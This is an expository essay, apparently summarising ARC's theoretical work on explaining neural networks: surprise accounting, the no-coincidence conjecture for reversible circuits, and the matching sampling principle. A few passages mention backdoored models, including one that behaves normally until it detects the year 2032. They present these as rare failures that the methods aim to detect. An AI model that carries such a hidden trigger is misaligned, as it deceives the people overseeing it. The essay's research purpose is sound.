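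A full list of gates and NOTs takes 45 bits and determines every output, but surprise accounting adds another bit for each of the 256 outputs. Someone working them out from the list would get TRUE every time, with no reason given. Ordinary information theory would add nothing, because the outputs follow logically from the list and so carry no new information. This difference makes surprise accounting useful for explanations but also harder to define, because we need probabilities for the results of calculations whose answers are already fixed.

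### Using the total as a target for search

In 2024, ARC planned to search by computer for explanations with low total surprise. The search would start from a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters, like the choices of "same" or "different" for the pairs in the circuit. For a realistic network, these might be the parameters of a second model that describes the network's internal activity. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, would then change these parameters in small steps to reduce the total surprise. Running the search alongside training would let the explanation take account of how the network came about, including any backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger).

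In the circuit, noticing the pattern of NOTs lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the final explanation depended on it. Had we noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs first, describing it would have taken 7 bits and saved none, because opposite gates give opposite outputs only if their inputs are also opposite. A search that accepts a fact only when it clearly lowers the total could therefore stop at 107 bits and miss the explanation that brings the total to 23.

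### When to stop looking

ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, because a low total doesn't show that we have found the best explanation. Optimisation can also be measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random candidates is 10 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise equals the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, because the behaviour is as surprising as that much optimisation should make it.

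ARC could apply this rule because it had built the circuit itself. It chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two halves with an OR. It concluded that there was no more structure to find, unless the construction was accidentally redundant.

In fact it was redundant. De Morgan's laws let us move every NOT in such a circuit back to the eight inputs of each half, swapping AND and OR whenever a NOT passes through a gate. The procedure is the same for every circuit of this shape, so it adds no surprise. The rewritten circuit needs 1 bit for the final OR, 8 bits for the opposite inputs and 7 bits for the opposite gates, which makes 16 bits instead of 23. Even this is more than necessary, because a pair of gates can both be ORs without changing the result. For example, (x OR y) OR (NOT x OR NOT y) is always TRUE. We only need to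 rule out pairs in which both gates are ANDs. Each pair has a three in four chance of avoiding this, so ruling it out adds 0.415 bits per pair, and the total falls to about 12 bits.

The stopping rule still applies, because it refers only to the amount of optimisation that the behaviour required. But ARC overestimated that amount by a factor of nearly two for a 15-gate circuit it had designed itself. The amount would be much harder to judge for a trained network, because training improves thousands of behaviours at once and nobody knows how to divide the optimisation between them.

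ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), which introduces a collection of tiny trained networks, applies the rule to a whole network instead. It defines a full understanding as an estimate of the network's performance whose total surprise is no greater than the optimisation used to select the network. The smallest example has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error in about 1 case in 13,000.

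The researchers first rescaled the network into an exactly equivalent form, which added no surprise because the same step works for any network of this design. They then checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of four of them was larger or smaller than 1 in size, which accounted for 14 bits. These facts divide the possible inputs into six regions, and within each region the network multiplies the two input numbers by fixed coefficients and subtracts one result from the other. In four regions, the researchers only had to check which coefficient was larger, which added 1 bit per region. In the other two, the coefficients had to be almost equal, and they agreed to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing is left to explain.

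ARC considers it plausible that 40 bits matches the optimisation in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Nobody measured the optimisation separately, so this is a judgement. The explanation is still small compared with the network, whose ten parameters take up 320 bits at 32 bits each.

### A possible limit set by the weights

A network whose parameters θ are |θ| bits long can contain at most |θ| bits of optimisation, however long it was trained, because training picks one of 2^|θ| possible settings. ARC uses this limit to reject some explanations. One could check a deeper network region by region, as in the ten-parameter case, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. The total surprise of those checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, so ARC wouldn't count the result as a full understanding, even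 if the answer was exact.

Suppose that whatever training produces, there is always an explanation with no more total surprise than the optimisation behind it. Since that optimisation is at most |θ| bits, no explanation would need to be larger than the network. The limit on optimisation is established, but it is only a hope that such an explanation always exists. Surprise accounting gives no reason to believe this beyond the examples where it has worked.

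The supposition is also difficult to test. It holds for the ten-parameter network, whose explanation takes 40 bits while its weights contain 320. But if researchers fail to explain a larger network in fewer bits than its weights contain, they may have missed the right explanation. To refute the supposition, somebody would have to show that no such explanation exists.

Even if this claim is true, it limits the surprise of π, not its length. Steps that work for every network of a given design add no surprise, but they make π longer if it has to spell them out, and they take time if the estimator has to carry them out. An explanation's total surprise could therefore be below |θ| bits even if π is longer than θ or the estimator is far too slow to use.

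### Networks that memorise

Some networks perform well partly because they have memorised facts. For example, a network might have learned the birthdays of 1,000 people. Each birthday is one of 365 days, or about 8.5 bits, so without an explanation, the network's correct answers carry 8,500 bits of surprise. One possible explanation is a lookup table of all the birthdays. The table leaves no surprise in the behaviour, but listing the birthdays takes the same 8,500 bits, so the surprise has only moved from the second term to the first.

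ARC considers a lookup table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. The birthdays probably have no better explanation, because no rule connects a name to a date. In a 2026 reply beneath *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher makes the general point that if we draw a function f at random and list pairs of x and f(x), no explanation of why each x goes with its f(x) is shorter than the list.

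For a network that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours, a table of all 3,481 sums would take about 20,500 bits. But the answers follow a rule, and an explanation of how the network carries it out could take far fewer. The table would then be a poor explanation, even though every entry is correct. If the network had memorised the sums instead of learning to add, the table might be the best explanation available, because π has to explain this network and not arithmetic in general.

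A table of memorised answers can't be much larger than the network that memorised them. There are about 2^8,500 possible lists of 1,000 birthdays, and a network with fewer than 8,500 bits of parameters has too few settings to store more than a tiny fraction of them. At 16 bits per parameter, a network needs at least about 530 parameters to memorise such a list. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't prevent explanations from staying within the size of the network. This assumes that the table lists only the answers, in an order fixed by the question. If the inputs were photographs and π had to include them too, π could easily be larger than the network.

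### Objections to the count

The figures for the circuit depend on what we regard as a random circuit. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit only if an AND was equally likely and no other kind of gate was possible. If all 16 possible functions of two inputs were equally likely, it would take 4 bits. We might also count the 3.9 bits needed to say which of the 15 gates we mean. ARC's researchers acknowledged in 2024 that their choice of what to regard as random was somewhat arbitrary, and that they had not overcome this obstacle to making the method formal.

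The theory of description length gives a partial answer. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because we can always include a translator between the two languages. That difference hardly matters for an explanation of a trillion bits, but it could be much larger than an explanation of 23 bits. The result also applies only to general-purpose languages, and choosing what counts as a random circuit may not be equivalent to choosing such a language.

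The count also depends on the estimator. An estimator with the circuit's 256 outputs built in would need no explanation. We can prevent this by fixing the estimator before anyone chooses the circuit, so that it can't contain those outputs.

Surprise accounting has much the same motivation as the older principle of minimum description length, but it is used to answer a different question. Under minimum description length, statisticians choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs as data, they would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarizes the data very well, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its 15 gates, also always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting the circuit is fixed, and the only choice is between explanations of it.

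A more practical problem is that total surprise is a poor guide to rare events. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses failures that are too rare to find by random sampling but could become much more likely when conditions change, such as that of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If such a failure occurs once in a trillion inputs and we score explanations on a million, it will almost certainly not appear in the sample. Describing its trigger would then add bits to the explanation and save none, so a search for the lowest total would leave the description out.

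Sometimes an explanation of the usual behaviour also covers the rare cases. If we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 per cent of the time, the pattern of gates and NOTs would still be a good explanation, and it would show that the other 1 per cent are also TRUE. But a hidden trigger may rely on parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. ARC has considered first finding an explanation of the network's overall performance, then adjusting it to concentrate on the rare outcomes. This needs an objective that gives rare outcomes more weight than the total surprise does.

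### Sampling as the new standard

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods mainly by comparing them with sampling. It gives a mechanistic estimator and a sampling procedure the same amount of computation and checks which has the smaller average squared error. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. *AlgZoo* still defines full understanding by surprise accounting, but ARC generally expects matching sampling to be easier and focuses less on full understanding. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) likewise presents matching sampling as a practical intermediate target on the way to understanding a network completely.

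The comparison is much easier to carry out, because anyone can run an estimator on a hundred networks and measure its errors without deciding how surprising each step of an explanation was. But an estimator's error and running time don't measure the length of the explanation it used, so ARC has to limit the length separately, with the O(|θ|) bound in its matching sampling principle.

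## Why a surprising fact should have a short explanation: the no-coincidence conjecture

Neither surprise accounting nor the comparison with sampling gives a reason to expect short explanations to exist. ARC bases that expectation on a general principle about mathematics. Its researchers worked out a precise version for circuits in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

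### The digits of pi

A number is normal if every sequence of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits. Each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair a hundredth of the pairs, and so on. Most mathematicians believe that the number pi is normal, but they are nowhere near a proof. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, points out that nobody can even rule out that every digit of pi beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

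Gowers, a Fields medallist, defends the belief that pi is normal by arguing that if it weren't, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Nearly all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits, but the 62.8 trillion digits that computers have calculated show none.

Gowers is a little less sure of the second step, because number theory has some misleading patterns. For example, e^(pi × √163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so anyone who stopped at twelve decimal places would take it for a whole number. It comes so close because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are whole numbers, 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are all tiny. But that pattern lasts a long time and then stops, whereas for pi to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to begin after trillions of digits, which he finds much harder to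 imagine.

The first step is the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic understanding of why, but they can prove it only by assuming unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

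The principle also differs from ordinary induction. Suppose 11 per cent of the first million digits of pi were 3s. By induction, we would expect about 11 per cent in the next million too, whereas by the no-coincidence principle we would expect the excess to have a reason. We might need to find that reason before we could tell whether the excess would continue.

Gowers applies the principle only to statements that are sufficiently natural, and much of his paper is about what makes a statement natural. Without this limit, we could search through thousands of contrived statements until we found one that was true by luck. ARC wants to use the length of the statement instead of mathematical taste. In Hilton's example, each statement takes 10 bits to pick out and has a 1 per cent chance of being true. There are 1,024 such statements, so about ten should be true by luck, without any further reason.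 A statement that takes n bits to pick out needs a reason only if its chance of being true was far below 1 in 2ⁿ.

Gowers's principle sets no limit on the length of the reason. ARC added one in its conjecture.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards because different inputs always give different outputs. In ARC's version, each gate replaces three bits with three new bits, so the circuit as a whole only shuffles the list of possible inputs.

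Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a single algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and a text π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

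- For every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

ARC thinks the exact definition of "random" probably doesn't matter much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. As a specific definition, it suggests n² layers of n gates each, with random wiring between layers and each gate drawn from the 40,320 possible reversible gates on three bits.

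To see why P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random circuit shuffles its inputs completely at random. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so we should expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so. If the outputs are roughly independent, the probability that none of them does is

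(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and about a million of those should give outputs that also end in twenty zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 2^1,500,000. A circuit of this size has 8,000 gates, and specifying them and their wiring takes about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^231,000 such circuits. Even if we checked them all, we shouldn't expect to find one that satisfies P(C) by luck.

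For small circuits, however, the chance isn't small enough to rule out accidents. When n = 10, it is about 1 in 2^1,478, but specifying a circuit takes about 26,000 bits, so an enormous number of circuits should have the property by accident. Only from about n = 17 is the chance so small that no circuit is expected to have it by accident. These small cases don't count against the conjecture, because a polynomial limit restricts only what happens as circuits grow.

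Some large circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, do satisfy P(C), but they have a structure that explains why. ARC conjectures that a text of polynomial length can always describe such a structure.

V may accept a circuit that lacks the property, so it is not a proof checker. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Whether P(C) holds depends only on those 2n bits, and 2ⁿ of their settings end in n zeros. Each has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Once π includes the fact that the first n bits never change, P(C) is no longer surprising. V has to accept the 37 per cent of such circuits that satisfy P(C), and unless it has some other way to tell them apart, it will also accept the 63 per cent that don't.

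### Why the circuits have to be reversible

ARC first tried circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and defined the coincidence as the output always being 1. This didn't work, because V could ignore the explanation π and run the circuit on a hundred random inputs. A random function would output 1 every time with probability 1 in 2^100, so this test would let V reject nearly all random functions.

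Random circuits built from ordinary gates also don't behave like random functions, because an ordinary gate can give the same output for different inputs. Once two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, they produce the same values in every later layer, so a deep circuit gradually loses the differences between its inputs. Many deep random circuits therefore always output 0 or always output 1, which makes a constant output unsurprising.

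In the second attempt, the circuits had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that no input produced an output of all zeros. V can't easily test this by sampling, because it would need about 2ⁿ random inputs to find an output of all zeros. But these were still ordinary circuits, and they lost the differences between their inputs. Reversible circuits preserve those differences, and P(C) is hard to test by sampling for the same reason.

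The claim that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles is partly a conjecture. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) improves on a 1996 result by Gowers and proves that fairly shallow random circuits are approximately "k-wise independent", meaning that the outputs for any k inputs look nearly as they would under a random shuffle. If this held exactly for every pair of inputs, a standard inequality would limit the chance of P(C) to about 1 in 2ⁿ. For n = 20 that limit is about one in a million, which is far higher than 1 in 2^1,500,000.

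The smaller figure requires treating a trillion outputs as independent all at once, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) cites a conjecture stronger than the theorem, that once a random reversible circuit is 4-wise independent, no efficient test can distinguish it from a random shuffle. According to Hilton, ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if P(C) turned out not to be rare.

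The choice of gates matters too. A Toffoli gate flips one of its bits only when the other two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore leaves an input of all zeros unchanged, so P(C) is always false. A verifier that rejects everything would then satisfy the conjecture. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by including every reversible gate on three bits.

### The difference between 99 and 100 per cent

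P(C) is easy to disprove with a single input that ends in n zeros and gives an output ending in n zeros. Proving it is much harder, because unless we know something about the circuit, we have to try all 2^(2n) inputs.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. "Does C have the property P(C)?" is in coNP, because an input that violates the property certifies a "no". If NP and coNP were the same class, every true P(C) would also have a certificate of polynomial length. Most experts, including ARC's researchers, believe that the classes are different.

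ARC shows that deciding P(C) is as hard as any question in coNP. The proof starts with an ordinary circuit D that has n input bits and one output bit. D is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1. From D, ARC builds a larger circuit, C′, that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ never changes x or y. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1. C′ is reversible because running it twice restores the original input.

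When z is all zeros, the input to C′ ends in n zeros. The output then also ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1, which makes P(C′) false, and in n ones if D(x) = 0. So P(C′) holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable", apparently by mistake.) If every true P(C) had a polynomial-length certificate, every unsatisfiable circuit would have one too, and NP would equal coNP.

If V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. So if NP and coNP are different, then for any verifier that never accepts a circuit for which P(C) is false, some circuits satisfy P(C) but have no certificate of polynomial length. ARC's conjecture can still be true in that case only because V is allowed to accept some circuits for which P(C) is false.

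Hilton argues that allowing V to make mistakes on 1 per cent of circuits makes its task much easier. Nearly all random objects look random. In a long random string of bits, for example, almost exactly half the bits are 0s, and there is no very long run of alternating 0s and 1s. V can therefore accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one in which some type of gate is far more common than expected, without checking whether P(C) is true.

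The circuits C′ from the reduction show how much easier this makes V's task. They leave two thirds of their bits unchanged, which random circuits almost never do, and π can record this. V can then accept all of them without deciding whether D is satisfiable. This makes the conjecture more believable, but it also means that V's acceptance may be very weak evidence that the property holds.

### How long the advice has to be

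The conjecture only requires the size of π to be polynomial in the size of the circuit, though ARC says in a footnote that it thinks a nearly linear limit is probably enough. Either limit could let π be larger than the circuit. In the example with n = 20, the circuit takes up about 29 kilobytes. π could take up about half a megabyte if the limit is the circuit's size times its logarithm, and nearly 7 gigabytes if the limit is the square of the circuit's size.

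The difference could matter for deliberately scrambled circuits. Suppose we start from a circuit that obviously satisfies P(C) and make many small random changes that don't affect what it computes. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study changes of this kind in reversible circuits as a way to hide how a program works. A full record of the changes would be a valid π, because V could undo them one at a time until it reached the obvious circuit. If the number of changes is polynomial, so is the length of the record, and these circuits don't contradict the conjecture. But if there are many more changes than gates, the record would be much longer than the circuit, and meeting the nearly linear limit would require a shorter explanation.

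ARC does have a positive result for a simpler problem, which it considered before reversible circuits. Hilton describes three groups of n points each, where any two points in different groups are linked with probability about 1/√n. A triangle is a set of three points, one from each group, all linked to one another. For n = 10,000 there are about 3 million links and a million triangles, give or take about 2,000. Hilton calls the number of triangles outrageous if it grows faster than n^1.75 by at least some small extra power of n. When n = 10,000, n^1.75 is ten million.

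Hilton reports that the no-coincidence principle is true in this case. For every large enough network of links with an outrageous number of triangles, some π makes the verifier accept. For a random network, the chance that any such π exists shrinks to zero as the network grows. Both the length of π and the verifier's running time are linear in the number of links. The time limit is necessary because a verifier allowed any polynomial running time could count the triangles without using π.

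He leaves the proof as an exercise, with the hint to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices, each recording the links between two groups. Following this hint, we can have the verifier first check the number of links at each point and accept if any of these numbers is unusual. If none is, there can be far too many triangles only if one matrix contains a pattern much stronger than chance would produce. Two lists of n numbers, with one number for each point in the two groups, are enough to show such a pattern, and the verifier can confirm it by going through the links once. For n = 10,000, π then has about 20,000 numbers, far fewer than the 3 million links.

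So in this case the explanation can be much smaller than the thing it explains. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. But ARC's researchers concluded that the result held for a fairly uninteresting reason, which was that these settings weren't rich enough, and moved on to circuits.

Westover, whose informal notes *refuting NCP* record some attempts to disprove the principle, was also unimpressed by the triangle example. One can count the triangles without any advice in roughly n² steps, or about 100 million for n = 10,000, so π saves a factor of only about thirty compared with reading the links once. Westover also noted that an excess of triangles is a claim that something exists, like the claims in NP, and one can support it by giving examples. Short certificates are in doubt for claims that something doesn't exist, such as P(C).

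### Reducing the verifier's mistakes

The 99 per cent threshold is arbitrary. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, suspected that V could be made to reject any share of random circuits below 100 per cent if π were allowed to be longer. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (de Bona, 2025) shows how this might work, given one extra assumption.

Suppose that V wrongly accepts some circuits for which P(C) is false. Each mistake has a certificate, made up of the π that V accepted and an input that shows P(C) to be false, so deciding whether C is one of V's mistakes is in NP. Because deciding P(C) is as hard as any problem in coNP, we can convert C into a new circuit, f(C), for which P is false exactly when C is one of V's mistakes.

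The stricter verifier requires one explanation for C and another for f(C). If P(C) is true, then C isn't a mistake, so P also holds for f(C) and both explanations exist. If C is a mistake, then P is false for f(C), and the stricter verifier wrongly accepts C only if V also wrongly accepts an explanation for f(C).

De Bona assumes that some translation always prevents this in at least a fixed fraction δ of cases, an assumption he named Reduction-Regularity. Each round then multiplies the share of mistakes by at most 1 − δ. If δ is one half, ten rounds reduce the share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

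The assumption could fail, because whatever structure in C made V err might survive the translation and make V err again on f(C). De Bona thought it reasonable to expect a translation through several intermediate problems to destroy the structure, but Hilton saw no particular reason why the assumption should be true.

The procedure can also make explanations much longer. If the translation squares the size of a circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the limit on π's length. After ten rounds, an explanation that began as linear could grow as the 1,024th power of the circuit's size. That is still polynomial, so the result supports a stronger version of the conjecture, but it gives no support to the hope that explanations stay small.

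Such methods could reduce V's mistakes only so far. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so if we could make mistakes rare enough with little extra computation, the fraction of circuits V gets wrong would fall below the fraction that a single circuit represents. V would then make no mistakes, and NP would equal coNP.

### Whether anyone could settle it

Neyman reported, based on discussions with a few professors in the field, that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. De Bona was also inclined to think it false. Westover expected the principle to hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

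A refutation would be extraordinarily difficult. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true. So anyone who refuted it would also have proved that NP and coNP differ, and this would settle the P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in computer science. (The P in that name has nothing to do with the property P(C).)

The obvious kind of counterexample also fails. Suppose somebody described an infinite family of circuits and proved that every one satisfies P(C). The proof has a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as π for every circuit in the family. Neyman replied that one might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without being able to identify the circuit.

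A proof of the conjecture may not exist either. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. The axioms probably can't rule out that some circuit satisfies P(C) by luck, even if that is extremely unlikely. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that very probably works.

ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits provide some weak evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that randomly chosen circuits with the property P(C) had a very obvious structure that explained it. He acknowledged that the experiments don't show what happens in large circuits, which the conjecture is about.

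Westover looked for evidence against the conjecture in random logic formulas. A random formula with many clauses is almost always unsatisfiable, but refutations of the standard kind usually have to be exponentially long. There is no coincidence here to explain, though, since a simple count of the possible solutions already gives us reason to expect none. Westover set the example aside for a related reason and reached no verdict in the notes.

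Nobody is known to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and ARC had stopped working on it directly by the time it was published. Its researchers warned that a clever verifier based on sampling might satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, in which case they would revise the statement. They thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. They wrote that if it turned out to be false for a good reason, they might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense, and change the direction of their research.

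### From random circuits to trained networks

ARC applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, and by the no-coincidence principle, something so surprising should have an explanation. But the conjecture is only about circuits, and a similar statement about networks could be true and still be useless.

One reader of ARC's post proposed such a statement for language models, where the property is that a model predicts text from some computable random process well on average. As in the original, for every model with the property there should be some π that makes V accept it, and for 99 per cent of random models there should be no such π.

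A trivial verifier would satisfy this. Let π be a single passage that the model predicts well, which must exist if the model predicts well on average. A randomly initialised model usually gives nearly equal probability to every next word, so it predicts no passage well. V can therefore distinguish a model that predicts well from a random one by running it once on π, without showing anything about how the model works.

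However, trained networks are all obviously different from random ones. Finding any sign of structure in a random circuit may be an achievement, and V can accept as soon as it finds one. We already know that trained networks have structure, and we want to know what they will do because of it. ARC needs π to help an estimator calculate a figure, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, but V only accepts or rejects.

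Language models also differ from circuits, which are purely mathematical objects, in that their success depends partly on facts about their training data, such as that "Barack" is often followed by "Obama". ARC's best guess in 2025 was that an explanation would absorb such facts much as the network did. The conjecture includes no estimate of how much space they would take up in the explanation.

In a more recent account of its research, ARC applies the principle to its estimators' errors. If an estimator works well on random networks but is wrong by many standard deviations on a trained one, some structure in the trained network should explain the error, and somebody could give that structure to the estimator as advice. The researcher who wrote the account admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that good examples in simple settings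 would be "a huge win", and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

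## The matching sampling principle: an explanation of the same order of size as the parameters

The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture only accepts or rejects, and its explanations may be much longer than the circuits they describe. In 2025, ARC published the matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture about neural networks that is stricter on both points. Under the MSP, an explanation of length O(|θ|) is enough for an estimator to calculate a network's average output as accurately as sampling would in the same time. Sampling needs no explanation, so the principle would be trivial if the estimator could sample. ARC therefore requires the estimator to be mechanistic.

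### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the network's average output from its structure, whereas someone who samples assumes that the inputs they haven't tried resemble the ones they have.

Suppose an explanation of a network gives an estimate of 0 for its average output and no other information. We run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and get 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the default of 0 for all the others. For n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

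This looks unreasonable, since a hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence that the network nearly always outputs 1. ARC doesn't dispute the evidence. It believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. But the estimator can't answer 1 until it has that explanation.

In its later account of the research, ARC gives a working rule of never assuming that any object's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The rule also covers parts of the network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sample inputs, the estimator can't assume that they generally do. This holds even if the estimator worked out the distribution of an earlier layer mechanistically and drew the 100 samples from that. The rule is strict because training has selected the parameters for looking good on the inputs that developers try, so good behaviour on those inputs may be a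 poor guide to behaviour on the rest.

The rule allows randomness. ARC's example is the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. (Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and λ(12) = −1.) Suppose we want the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), but only have time to calculate it for m of them. To sample, we would pick m numbers at random, add up their values and divide by m. A mechanistic estimator can use the same m numbers, but it presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated. Its guess for each remaining number therefore stays at 0 whatever values it calculates, so it divides the sum by 2³⁰ instead of m.

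With a sample of a million numbers, sampling is typically off by about 0.001. If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the true average is only about 0.00003 away from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is about 30 times as accurate. This accuracy depends on the presumption that the values of λ are unrelated. Mathematicians can prove that λ is +1 about half the time, but they can't prove that presumption, although ARC notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. For a function that was always +1, the same method would return 0.001 instead of 1. ARC accepts that such presumptions sometimes fail, and claims only that when one does, there is a heuristic argument that would correct the estimate.

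### Stating the principle

Time(M_θ) is the time it takes to run the network once, and ε is the tolerance, which sets how accurate the estimate has to be. If we average the outputs of 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with about equal probability, the variance is 1/4 and the estimate is typically off by half a percentage point.

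ARC's first attempt at the principle went as follows. For every architecture M (the general form of the network, before training sets its parameters), there is an estimator G. For every θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|). For every ε above 0, G then meets three conditions:

- It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
- It is mechanistic.

G is the same for every network with a given architecture, so it can't contain facts about a particular θ. We also have to fix π before we know ε, so the same π has to work for both rough and precise estimates, and any extra precision has to come from a longer calculation.

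Only the third condition prevents G from ignoring π and sampling. It also has to exclude subtler tricks, such as π listing a few thousand inputs as typical and G averaging the network's outputs on them. ARC doesn't require G to check the contents of π, so we can reject this estimator only by arguing that it isn't mechanistic. Until somebody defines "mechanistic", the principle can't provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, as FAR.AI suggests it could in its summary of a talk by Hilton. ARC says that in practice its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

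The first attempt also lets π simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, a context c, and asks for the average over x in each context. If the network plays chess, for instance, c could be a position and x the random choices in the rest of the game, so that the average is the probability of winning from that position. π has to be ready before anyone draws c at random. The condition on the error becomes

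E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x.

π can still store the answers if there are only a few contexts. But contexts of 50 bits have about 10¹⁵ possible values, and a table of that many answers wouldn't fit in an explanation for a network with a trillion parameters. If the network ignores c, then π can get away with containing the one answer, but the principle covers every θ, including those for which the answers differ from one context to the next.

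The condition limits only the average error over contexts. ARC couldn't require accuracy in every context, because c might encode a program that the network runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, without advice about that program, because π can't depend on c. Limiting only the average error means that G may be wrong about rare contexts. If one context in a trillion leads to a catastrophe, G can miss every such context without breaking the condition, unless ε² is also around one in a trillion.

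ARC also shows that ε is almost unnecessary. M_θ can be made into a larger network that takes m separate inputs, runs M_θ on each and outputs the average. The larger network has the same parameters and the same average output, but its variance is m times smaller and each run takes m times as long. An estimator that matches a single random run of the larger network therefore matches m runs of M_θ. So it is almost enough to require that an estimator be as accurate as one sample and take about as long as one run. The reduction isn't complete, because the same estimator would have to work for every m.

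### Structure goes into the explanation, accidents into the running time

In ARC's circuit, where ten of the 100 bits are relevant, π should list those ten bits but leave out the figure of 49 per cent. Nothing in the circuit explains that figure, so the estimator has to find it by running the 1,024 cases.

If there isn't time for all 1,024 runs, the estimator does as many as it can and counts each remaining output as one half. We can compare its typical error with that of sampling by treating the 1,024 outputs as coin tosses.

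| Runs | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of the estimator with π |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 points | 0 |

Without π, the estimator would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of inputs, so its answer would stay at 50 per cent and its error at about one percentage point. Sampling typically does better than that after about 2,500 runs, and after 10,000 it would reveal the discrepancy fairly clearly, so the MSP would fail for this circuit. π prevents this with a few dozen bits of text, enough to name ten of the 100 inputs.

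The estimator's advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where its typical error is half that of sampling. ARC says it asks only that the estimator match sampling because of cases like this, where the answer depends on many chance details and there is time to examine only some of them. Knowing the structure doesn't help much in such cases.

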